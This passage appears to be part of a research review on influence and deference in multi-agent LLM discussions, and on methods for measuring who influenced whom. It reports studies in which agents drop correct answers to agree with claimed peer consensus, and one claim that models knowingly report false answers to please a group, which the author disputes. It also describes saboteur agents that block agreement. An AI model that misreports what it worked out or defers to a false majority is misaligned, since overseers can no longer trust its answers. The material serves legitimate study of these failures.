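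Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the agents, rather than the model's ability, decide the outcome. The rules clearly matter a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested three rounds of messages, memory and the alternative prompts only on that model. Under identical default rules, results ranged from 25% to 90% across models, which suggests that differences between models matter too.

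### Role, history and evidence in the prompt

A discussion prompt usually contains a role, some history and perhaps documents. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) removed these parts one at a time in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*. Agents playing a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussed land use for ten rounds, on questions such as whether farmers should be kept from expanding into sensitive areas. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and each could draw on three passages from its own collection of documents.

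A judge model scored each message on whether it addressed the message before it and whether it opposed that message. A novelty score measured how much an agent's message differed from that agent's previous one. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| Prompt contains | Addresses last message | Opposes last message | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Role | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
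| Documents | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Role and documents | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Role and history | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| History and documents | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Agents given a role argued more, while agents given the history repeated themselves more and, in every comparison, opposed one another less. The repetition fits what Laban and Hayashi saw in single conversations, where models kept building on their own earlier replies. The drop in opposition is harder to explain. Agents may become more agreeable once they can read one another's messages, or they may object less because their objections have already been answered.

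In the first column, agents that saw only the question scored 0.90 for addressing the last message, which they had not been shown. No condition scored higher, and 0.90 is probably the maximum, because the first of the ten rounds has no earlier message to address. The judge apparently gave credit to almost anything on the topic, since one message about farmland will often seem to answer another. The score did fall to 0.67 when all three agents ran on Qwen3-8B, but a high score is no evidence that an agent has read its peers' messages, let alone taken up what they wrote.

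Opposition is also a poor sign that agents are taking account of their peers' messages. When the prompt told agents to state their role's position before giving reasons, they disagreed more often (opposition rose from 0.28 to 0.45) but also repeated more of what they had already written (novelty fell from 0.43 to 0.26).

Bo and colleagues also tried a template that made agents extract the supporting arguments, threats, conflicts and chances for cooperation from the history before replying. Novelty rose from 0.43 to 0.62 in the land-use discussions and from 0.47 to 0.62 in a second set, on education. According to the paper's text, the template increased rebuttal, but in its results table opposition fell from 0.28 to 0.22 on land use and from 0.15 to 0.07 on education. None of these scores measures accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers.

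### A prompt that claims the others agree

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, used a task with one correct answer and no live discussion. The model had to find an ID by following three linked facts through a log, from an authorisation session to a token to a signature. Every prompt included a wrong ID near the start as a preliminary guess. Some prompts also named other AI models as auditors who would evaluate the answer. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt also stated that they had all settled on the wrong ID. The auditors were not real agents and gave no reasons.

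The researchers embedded this puzzle in 100 texts from each of three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software problems) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). They tested each text with 25 versions of the auditor list on each of three models, for a total of 22,500 runs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no view stated | Two auditors agree on wrong ID | Five auditors agree on wrong ID |
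|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
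| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Without auditors, no model adopted the wrong ID in more than 2% of runs, even though it was already in the prompt. When GPT-5.4 was told that two auditors had endorsed the ID, it adopted it in 74% of runs on SWE-bench. It was given no argument for the ID, and it could otherwise find the right answer every time.

Deference does not explain all of the drop. On Multi-Challenge, naming one auditor without giving any opinion cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%, but the model adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of runs. It seems to have stopped doing the puzzle. This difference matters because an overseer can check a wrong ID against the log but has nothing to check when the agent gives no answer.

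Most scores were lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with three or five, but the mix of named models changed along with their number, so the effect of number alone is uncertain. The order of the names also affected scores. With the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 was right 21% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 31% when it listed GPT first. The largest difference from name order was 24 points.

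Shehata and Li argue that models often work out the correct answer and then deliberately report a false one to please the group. Their evidence is weak. They had a judge model score, from 1 to 5, how many of the relevant facts appeared in the written reasoning, then divided the score by 5. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench with two auditors, the result was 0.68 while accuracy was 0.23, and they interpret the gap as concealed knowledge. But a trace with none of the facts still scores 0.2, and a model can cite two facts out of three without reaching the answer. On GAIA, the same model scored about 0.2 while getting every answer right, so its written reasoning there doesn't show what it had worked out, as Shehata and Li acknowledge.

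The experiment also can't separate the effect of a claim from the effect of a second auditor agreeing with it, because no prompt had only one auditor endorsing the wrong ID. The auditors were also always wrong when they agreed, so Claude's steady scores may mean that it considered their claim and rejected it, or that it ignores auditors whatever they say. A model that ignores its peers would be useless in a discussion where they had found a real mistake.

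Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, also simulated peer agreement and found that it turned correct answers into wrong ones at rates of 44% to 98%. The same pattern appeared in models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like and which researchers often blame for such behaviour. Training for good behaviour reduced the pattern somewhat. If these findings hold more widely, deference comes at least partly from learning to continue text, in which a statement that several people agree on is usually true.

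### Giving way to peers and averaging with experts

Simulated agreement isolates the effect of a claim, but live peers also give reasons, good and bad. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) both document agents giving up correct answers in live debates. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that agents did better correcting their own work alone than debating in teams of ten copies of the same small model, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

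According to *CONSENSAGENT*, deference can also make a discussion longer, because agents that echo one another need extra rounds to reach agreement. To address this, its method rewrites the prompts during the debate based on the agents' behavior. The paper reports higher accuracy than single agents and other debate methods on six reasoning datasets.

An agent can make the opposite mistake and give a peer too little weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes groups that averaged the members' views even when told which member was the expert. Averaging can lead to the wrong decision even though it seems fair and uses the expert's message.

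Suppose the valve buyers know that the delivery agent is their expert on freight. This agent puts Arden's freight at €0.80 a valve, and the other two put it at zero because they assume it is included. If the group averages the three figures, it gets €0.27. Arden then seems to cost €9.37 a valve, less than Belmont's €9.40, and the group makes the same €5,000 mistake as if it had ignored the expert. To choose correctly, it would have to give the expert's figure a weight of more than 37.5%. Equal weighting gives each member 33.3% in a group of three and 20% in a group of five.

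Averaging makes sense when all members are about equally good and make independent errors, because the errors partly cancel out. It fails when one member knows something and the others are guessing, or when a dishonest member names an extreme figure.

### Groups that never decide

Groups can also fail by not reaching any agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game played by groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on any one of the starting numbers. The agents took simultaneous turns and saw a summary of everyone's latest number and reasons. They had 50 rounds, but the game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop.

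Of all the groups, 41.6% reached a valid agreement. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents did so in 67.4% of runs, and groups of Qwen3-8B agents in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of rounds, and very few settled on an invalid number. Berdoz and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about stronger models.

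A simple rule solves the task. If the starting numbers are 7, 19, 31 and 44 and everyone switches to the lowest, the group agrees on 7 after one exchange. The prompt instead instructed the agents to look at what most agents were proposing. No number has a majority at the start, so each agent has to guess which one the others will move to, and they may all move to different numbers in the next round. This is the opposite of the forks problem, where the agents failed because they made the same choice.

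Warning agents that their group might contain saboteurs trying to prevent agreement made agreement less common, even when there were no saboteurs. With Qwen3-14B, the rate of valid agreement was 59.1% with the warning and 75.4% without it, and groups without the warning finished in about half the time. Adding even one real saboteur to a group of eight made agreement far less common, because the group failed to finish; it still rarely accepted an invalid number.

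### Why telling agents to agree or disagree more has a cost

Developers may tell agents to be more sceptical if they give in too easily, or to cooperate if they never reach agreement. Either instruction changes how often an agent gives in, but doesn't help it tell good objections from bad ones.

Consider only disagreements between an agent and a peer in which one of them is right. Let $r$ be the share in which the agent is right, $a$ its chance of switching when the peer is right, and $b$ its chance of switching when the peer is wrong. The agent ends with the right answer in a share of

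$$A = r(1-b) + (1-r)a$$

of these cases. An instruction that makes the agent switch more often, whoever is right, adds some amount $d$ to both $a$ and $b$. The result changes by

$$\Delta A = d\,(1-2r).$$

More agreement therefore helps an agent that is usually wrong when it disagrees and harms one that is usually right. A developer who doesn't know $r$ can't tell which instruction to give, and $r$ may differ from one question to the next.

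For example, take 100 disagreements in which the agent is right 60 times:

| Behaviour | Own right answers kept (of 60) | Corrections accepted (of 40) | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches half the time | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Told to agree more, switches 80% of the time | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Told to resist, switches 20% of the time | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Checks objections, accepts 80% of good ones and 20% of bad ones | 48 | 32 | 80 |

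The instruction to resist improves the total by six, but the agent now rejects 32 of the 40 corrections. An overseer with a valid point in this discussion would usually fail to persuade the agent. Only the last row improves both columns, because there $a$ and $b$ move in opposite directions. Real instructions won't shift $a$ and $b$ by exactly the same amount, and a strong model may respond to "be sceptical" by checking more carefully. The experiments with fixed agreement claims can't detect this, since they measure only $b$.

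### Procedures that avoid the trade

When any choice will do as long as the agents coordinate, the harness can fix a rule in advance. The numbering rule for the forks does this, and "take the lowest number" would do it in the game of Berdoz and colleagues. Neither rule requires an agent to judge whether a peer is right, so agents can't go wrong by deferring too much or too little. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to groups with saboteurs. Classical theory guarantees that suitable algorithms can reach agreement when a fully connected group has at least $3B+1$ members, where $B$ is the number of saboteurs, so a group of four can tolerate one. Agents that relied on prompts alone failed to agree well within this limit. They agreed again when the harness passed their proposals through a filter from that theory, of a type that discards extreme values and combines the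 rest.

In the valve discussion, such a filter would discard the overseer's price, just as a filter based on the majority view would. Such a filter produces agreement whether or not the agreed figure is true.

When a question has a right answer, agents need to judge each objection on its merits. A prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) instructs each agent to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' responses, and then to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific step with a wrong number, formula or factual claim. Under this rule, an agent would consider the overseer's freight correction but not another agent's remark that Arden is clearly cheapest, no matter how many agents repeated it.

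The prompt has two weaknesses. It contains the peers' answers along with the instruction to work independently first, so the model has already processed those answers when it starts to write. A harness can enforce the order by making two calls. It leaves the peers' messages out of the first call and stores the agent's own derivation before showing them in the second. The second weakness is that a message can be useful without pointing out a mistake. In a hidden profile, the news that a dam is about to release water adds a fact but doesn't correct anyone's step, so an agent that applied the test strictly could ignore it. The test should also admit new facts that would change the answer.

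A harness can also pass on agents' reasons without reporting how many agents hold each view. Shehata and Li's results suggest that this would protect some models, since the same wrong ID did little harm unless the prompt attributed it to a group. However, leaving out the count removes useful information when agents have worked independently, because three separate calculations that agree are better evidence than one. After the first exchange, agents often agree only because they have copied each other, and the count then adds little.

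An experiment has to include peers that are right as well as peers that are wrong to show whether any of these procedures works better than a plain instruction. In half of the runs of the log puzzle, the prompt could give the auditors the correct ID and plant an error in the model's own working. The researchers could then report how often the model accepts a correct correction and how often it accepts a wrong one.

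## Working out who influenced whom

Suppose the quality agent favours Arden in round 3, reads the overseer's message about freight, and favours Belmont in round 4. The message may have changed its answer, or the agent might have switched anyway, since harnesses usually ask agents to reconsider in every round and a model can answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next. *Influence* is the difference between what an agent says or does after receiving another agent's message and what it would have said or done without that message. A trace contains only the run with the message, so measuring influence requires either another run without it or an assumption about how that run would have gone.

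### Agents that change their answers alone

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five agents that were all copies of GPT-4o. The agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions with identical prompts and disagreed on 1,048. For 1,040 of these, each agent answered again in three separate runs that all started from its first answer, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. In one run the agent learned nothing about the others, in another it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

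| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without any information about peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer when alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Switched to a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call it "reconsideration instability" when an agent changes its answer without seeing a peer's. They use "strict conformity" only for the 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it.

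Agents changed 2,436 of their answers after seeing their peers' answers. In 1,342 of these cases (55.1%), the same agent also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same one. The changes in those cases are therefore not good evidence that peers influenced the agent.

Some of the 960 cases are probably also due to chance, because each agent had only one solitary run and might have changed its answer in another. In the published counts, agents changed only after seeing the answers in 1,094 cases, and only when alone in 581. The answers may have reassured some of those 581, but randomness could also explain them, and it would then account for some of the 1,094 too. The difference is 513 cases, or about 10% of all pairs.

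The 37% for solitary changes is high partly because the questions were selected because copies of GPT-4o disagreed on them despite identical prompts, which means its answers to them are unstable. On all 198 questions of a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate varied even more between models. On the main test, without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. A control run therefore needs to use the same model and prompt as the run it is compared with.

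Reading their peers' reasoning made individual agents somewhat more accurate. They got 45.9% of the disputed questions right, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, so a low number of corrections doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore their peers.

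### Irrelevant text as a control

A debate prompt is also longer than the prompt for an agent working alone, and the extra text may change an agent's answer regardless of its content. Bertalanič and Fortuna, who found that their small models did better alone than in debating teams of ten, tested this by giving agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows accuracy after three rounds on a set of mathematics problems with unusual numbers and a set of hard questions, mostly in science and mathematics.

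| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
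| Llama-3.1-8B, hard questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Qwen's score in mathematics more than doubled when agents debated, but it rose just as much in controls where agents never read one another's work. The gain must therefore come from revising the answer several times and from the vote among ten agents at the end.

Ministral's mathematics scores show why irrelevant text is a useful control. Compared with reconsidering alone, its score was 27.6 points lower with debate and 17.0 points lower with unrelated reasoning. Most of the drop therefore didn't depend on what peers wrote about the problem. This split is approximate because unrelated reasoning isn't neutral and might contain useful arithmetic or formatting. All results except Qwen's in mathematics also come from only 100 questions.

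Peers' messages clearly increased agreement among the agents. In mathematics, an average of 83.5% of Qwen agents gave the same answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after working alone. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. This influence did not improve accuracy, and much of the final agreement would have arisen without any discussion.

### A stubborn agent in numbers

Control runs cost money, so researchers also try to infer influence from how views move during a single discussion. A common tool is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and comes from the study of human groups. As *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains, it describes people who defend their initial positions while discussing them with others. In a simple version, agent $i$ has view $x_i^{(t)}$ after round $t$, and its next view is

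$$x_i^{(t+1)} = (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i^{(0)} + \lambda_i \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is agent $i$'s responsiveness, from 0 to 1, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. Each agent's weights for the others add up to 1. An agent always repeats its first view if $\lambda_i = 0$ and adopts the weighted average of the others' views if $\lambda_i = 1$.

Suppose the valve buyers estimate Arden's freight charge in cents per valve. The delivery agent starts at 80, and the price and quality agents start at 0. Each has a responsiveness of 0.5 and gives the other two equal weight. In round 1, the other two agents' estimates average 40 for the price agent, so it moves halfway from 0 to 40 and arrives at 20. The delivery agent moves halfway from 80 to the others' average of 0 and arrives at 40. The table shows this round and a second one, then the same two rounds with the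 price agent's responsiveness set to zero.

| | Price agent | Quality agent | Delivery agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 80 | 26.7 |
| All responsive, round 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 26.7 |
| All responsive, round 2 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 26.7 |
| Price agent unresponsive, round 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20.0 |
| Price agent unresponsive, round 2 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 18.3 |

The quality agent follows the same rule both times but ends at 10 instead of 15, because the price agent keeps pulling it towards zero.

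Now suppose the price agent is as responsive as the others, but the harness never delivers their messages to it. The only view in its context is its own, so its next estimate is half of 0 plus half of 0, and it stays at 0 in every round. The other two agents' estimates are also the same as before. Nobody could tell from the estimates alone whether the price agent ignored the messages or never received them. The same problem arises when an agent's outgoing messages are lost, because the estimates match those of a run in which the other agents received the messages and gave them no weight.

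If the discussion continues, the views settle, and their final average is a weighted average of the starting views. When all three agents are responsive, each starting view has a weight of one third. When the price agent is unresponsive, its starting view has a weight of five ninths (56%), and the other two have two ninths each. A delivery fault that cut the price agent off would therefore make it appear the most influential member of the group.

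### Why confident agents carry more weight

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted an extended version of this model to discussions among five agents. A view is now a set of probabilities $b_i$ for the possible answers, $s_i$ is the agent's initial view, and the agent can also hold on to its latest view:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t).$$

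For agent $i$, $\gamma_i$ measures stubbornness and $\alpha_i$ measures how much of its latest view it retains. An agent's influence is the weight of its initial view in the group's final view, as in the valve example. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models and discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds.

Bause and colleagues found that confident agents had more influence. They count an agent as fully confident when it puts all its probability on one answer and as not confident at all when it considers every answer equally likely. An agent's confidence relative to the other agents predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. Agents did not tell one another these probabilities, so the effect must have come through what they wrote and how firmly they held to it. An agent's assigned role also mattered, which may mean that sounding confident gives an agent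 extra influence.

A statistical model using these and other features was about 90% accurate at identifying whether an agent would be the most influential in its group. But only one agent in five can be the most influential, so answering "no" every time would be right about 80% of the time if the test contained all five agents from each group.

Stubborn agents were the most influential, and confident agents tended to be more stubborn. The link between stubbornness and influence is partly built into the equation, since the unresponsive price agent's weight rose from 33% to 56% without any change in what it wrote. The equation's close fit to the discussions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with five agents it has 25 free parameters, which Bause and colleagues let vary from question to question. Some of that variation may be noise.

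Following confident agents helps only if they are more often right. According to a theorem by Bause and colleagues, a group beats its best single member when

$$\text{specialisation gain} + \text{diversity} > \text{routing regret}.$$

The specialisation gain is how much better the group could do by following the best agent on each question instead of the best agent overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different views, and routing regret is the loss from giving weight to the wrong agents. When agents are overconfident, routing regret can outweigh both benefits. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every small model they tested, and debate made confidence an even worse guide to which answers were correct.

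An agent can also gain influence where no answer is right or wrong. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents agree on one of three meaningless five-letter labels. Eight agents ran on each of three models from the same family, and each agent's memory began with 20 copies of its model's label. At each step, one random agent said a label and another added it to its memory. In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. In simpler games between 12 agents on a stronger model and 12 on a weaker one, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time.

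Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how consistent each model's output is. If a label fills 60% of a strong model's memory, the model will output it more than 60% of the time, so a few other labels hardly change its output. Weaker models vary more and drift towards the label they receive repeatedly. When the researchers mixed three similar-sized models from different families, none clearly dominated.

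The Friedkin-Johnsen model also assumes that agents read one another's views accurately, which is doubtful when views pass through text. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four models each distorted beliefs in a different way when passing them on. The GPT models made beliefs more extreme, while Llama shifted them all downwards. If an agent overreacts to a message, a fitted weight can't show whether the writer overstated its view or the reader was too easily swayed.

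### Changing one message and running the rest again

A more direct test restores a discussion to the point where one message appeared, changes that message, and lets the rest run again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, turned this into a method for working out how much each message contributed to a team's result:

1. Restore the record up to the message.
2. Insert one of several alternatives that the same agent might have written.
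3. Run the rest of the discussion to the end, several times for each alternative.
4. Compare the average result of each alternative with the average of the others.

Such comparisons need many reruns. If there are $n$ alternatives with $c$ reruns each, and results for a given alternative have variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated value of an alternative has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)}.$$

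Suppose a discussion ends with the right supplier about half the time, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. If we compare the overseer's message with one alternative, using 20 reruns of each, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a real effect of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. With 200 reruns of each, the standard error falls to 5 points.

Reruns still rank messages much better than a trained model's predictions do. In a team of two agents, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four reruns each and compared the ranking with one based on sixteen separate reruns. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that both used sixteen. A model trained on the same data to predict the value of a message reached 0.29.

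The simplest change is to delete the message, but Chen and colleagues warn that this alters more than its content. If agents normally read "Plan from the first agent:" followed by a plan, deletion leaves them with a heading and nothing under it, which may never occur in an ordinary run. Let $\pi(\varnothing)$ be the probability that the first agent would have written an empty message. When later agents read the message word for word, the total variation distance between what they read in normal runs and what they read after deletion is at least

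$$1 - \pi(\varnothing).$$

This distance is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. It is 1 for an agent that never sends empty messages. More reruns don't help, because every rerun still shows how the team behaves with a blank in the prompt. Deletion measures the overall effect of the agent's presence, including that of a shorter or stranger prompt.

Replacing a message with another draft can also miss the message's influence. Suppose the overseer would have mentioned the €0.80 freight charge in every draft. Swapping drafts then makes no difference to the vote, even if the group would have chosen Arden without the overseer. The swap shows only that the wording didn't matter. Testing whether the freight figure mattered requires a replacement message that leaves it out.

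A message can also influence a reply without affecting the result. Chen and colleagues measure this influence separately, using the mutual information between which alternative the next agent read and its reply. A value near zero means that the agent responds in much the same way whichever alternative it reads.

A rerun is exact only if the harness restores everything that affects what follows. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the harness has recorded every tool result, memory entry and choice of speaker. In the second, it redraws random components from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. In the third, the record lacks something relevant, such as the state of a website an agent visited, and the method offers no guarantee. A trace that contains only messages would often fall into the third case.

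### One message under seven conditions

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* shows that the effect of a message can depend heavily on what replaces it. Pairs of agents played ten-round games with two possible actions. When they could exchange one-sentence messages before each move, they switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages.

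To find out why, the researchers took finished games, kept the history of play as it was, and changed only the latest message in each prompt. They then calculated the model's probability $p_t$ of choosing A in each round. The expected rate of switching between two rounds is

$$p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)\,p_{t+1}.$$

The table shows how much each message reduced this rate, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the message increased switching.

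| Message in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own text, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's text, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

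The partner's message appears to reduce Qwen's switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, by 5.5 points compared with unrelated text, and by 21.1 points compared with unrelated text presented as the partner's. These comparisons measure different things, so researchers who make a claim about influence need to state what replaced the message.

The author named in the prompt also had a large effect, and in these games it seems to have mattered more than which agent had written the message. Qwen's own text had as much effect as the partner's when the prompt attributed it to the partner, and the partner's text lost about two thirds of its effect when attributed to Qwen.

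Granite's results show a limit of such tests. Over whole games, communication reduced its switching by 73.5 points, yet the latest message had almost no effect in the replay. The influence may have built up through earlier messages and the moves they led to, which the replay kept fixed. Detecting it would require changing an early message and regenerating everything after it.

*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* also separates answers from the models that usually give them. Small models mostly defer to larger ones, but when the researchers rotated the answers among the models, larger models deferred to smaller ones more often. Some of a large model's apparent authority may therefore come from the answers it gives.

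Researchers can also keep a peer's answer fixed and change only the support for it. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave only the answer and in 64.8% when the peer insisted that it was correct. Adding generic text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing raised the rate to 78.2%, and a specific but faulty argument raised it to 87.0%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text lowered the rate from 23.8% to 11.8%, but the faulty argument again misled the model most often, in 37.2% of cases.

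### Scores calculated from a transcript

Reruns are impractical for large collections of old transcripts, and some debates have no correct answer to compare results against. For these cases, *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that need only the agents' stated positions and a rating of their reasoning. In debates on politics and city planning, each agent $a$ takes a position $x_a^t$ from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in round $t$, and a judge model gives its reasoning a score $q_a^t$ from 0 to 1.

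*Engagement* is the average change of position, weighted by the quality of the reasoning. For $A$ agents and $T$ rounds, it is

$$\frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\bigl|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\bigr|.$$

*Responsiveness* measures whether agents move towards the rest of the group. An agent's move counts if it satisfies

$$\bigl|x_a^t - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\bigr| < \bigl|x_a^{t-1} - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\bigr|,$$

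where $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$ is the average position of the other agents in the previous round. Better reasoning again gives the move more weight.

*Influence asymmetry* measures whether one agent dominates. An agent gets credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all the credit, the asymmetry is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The result is 0 if all agents share the credit equally and 1 if one agent has all of it. A fourth score, *balance*, penalises groups that agree all at once or keep alternating between moving closer together and further apart.

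Pitre and colleagues had three annotators judge which debate was better in each of 60 pairs per topic. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73. The table shows how often each measure favoured the debate that most annotators preferred. The ranges cover both topics and four groups of debates, three with a single model and one with a mixture. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

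| Measure | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.48–0.53 |
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 0.51–0.57 |
| Overall score from a judge model | 0.56–0.63 |
| Engagement | 0.61–0.68 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67–0.73 |
| Low influence asymmetry | 0.65–0.76 |
| All process measures combined | 0.70–0.75 |

The process measures did better than the alternatives, but the comparison favours them. The annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are largely the qualities the scores are meant to capture. Their agreement with the scores suggests that the formulas match what people mean by these words, but it is weaker evidence that the formulas identify good debates in general. The samples are also small, and even a figure based on all 60 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

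The scores fell when Pitre and colleagues introduced deliberate faults. Telling agents to ignore one another lowered responsiveness by 79% and engagement by 21%. Telling them to agree without evidence lowered responsiveness by only 31%, so agents that copied others uncritically still received much of the normal responsiveness score.

None of the four scores compares a debate with what the agents would have done alone, so an agent that would have moved towards the group anyway counts as responsive. An agent can also listen to others without being counted as responsive. Suppose four of five agents are at −1, favouring Arden, and the fifth is at 2 because it knows about the freight charge. One of the four accepts the correction and moves to 2. The average of the other four agents is −0.25, so the agent's distance from the group grows from 0.75 to 2.25, and the move doesn't count as responsive.

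Influence credit has a similar flaw. When an agent moves towards Belmont, every agent that already favoured Belmont gets credit, including one whose messages the harness lost. Counting how often each agent takes part doesn't solve this. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) found that how often a controlling program called on an expert model was a poor guide to that expert's importance.

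On 100 multiple-choice questions, higher process scores correlated with correct answers (rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.57 for the combined measures). When the majority started out wrong, the group recovered in 74% of high-scoring debates and 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a group can recover only if agents change their answers, and such changes raise the engagement score.

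### What an agent can tell about its own influence

An agent in a discussion has to judge its influence with less information than a researcher has. It can't rerun the round without its message, and it usually can't see the other agents' prompts. In the label game of Minegishi and colleagues, speaking doesn't change the speaker's memory, so an agent gets no direct sign of whether the listener adopted its label. In most discussions an agent does see the replies, but they can lead it to overestimate or underestimate its influence.

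An agent may think it has influenced another agent when it hasn't. Hao and colleagues found that 55.1% of the changes of answer that followed a peer's message also occurred without peers, which suggests that an agent will often be wrong if it credits its own message for every such change. With four peers in view, even a change that a peer did cause may be due to another agent. Polite replies are also unreliable evidence of influence. In the valve run where the harness dropped the freight figure before the vote, the overseer could have read the agents' promises and decided that no reminder was necessary.

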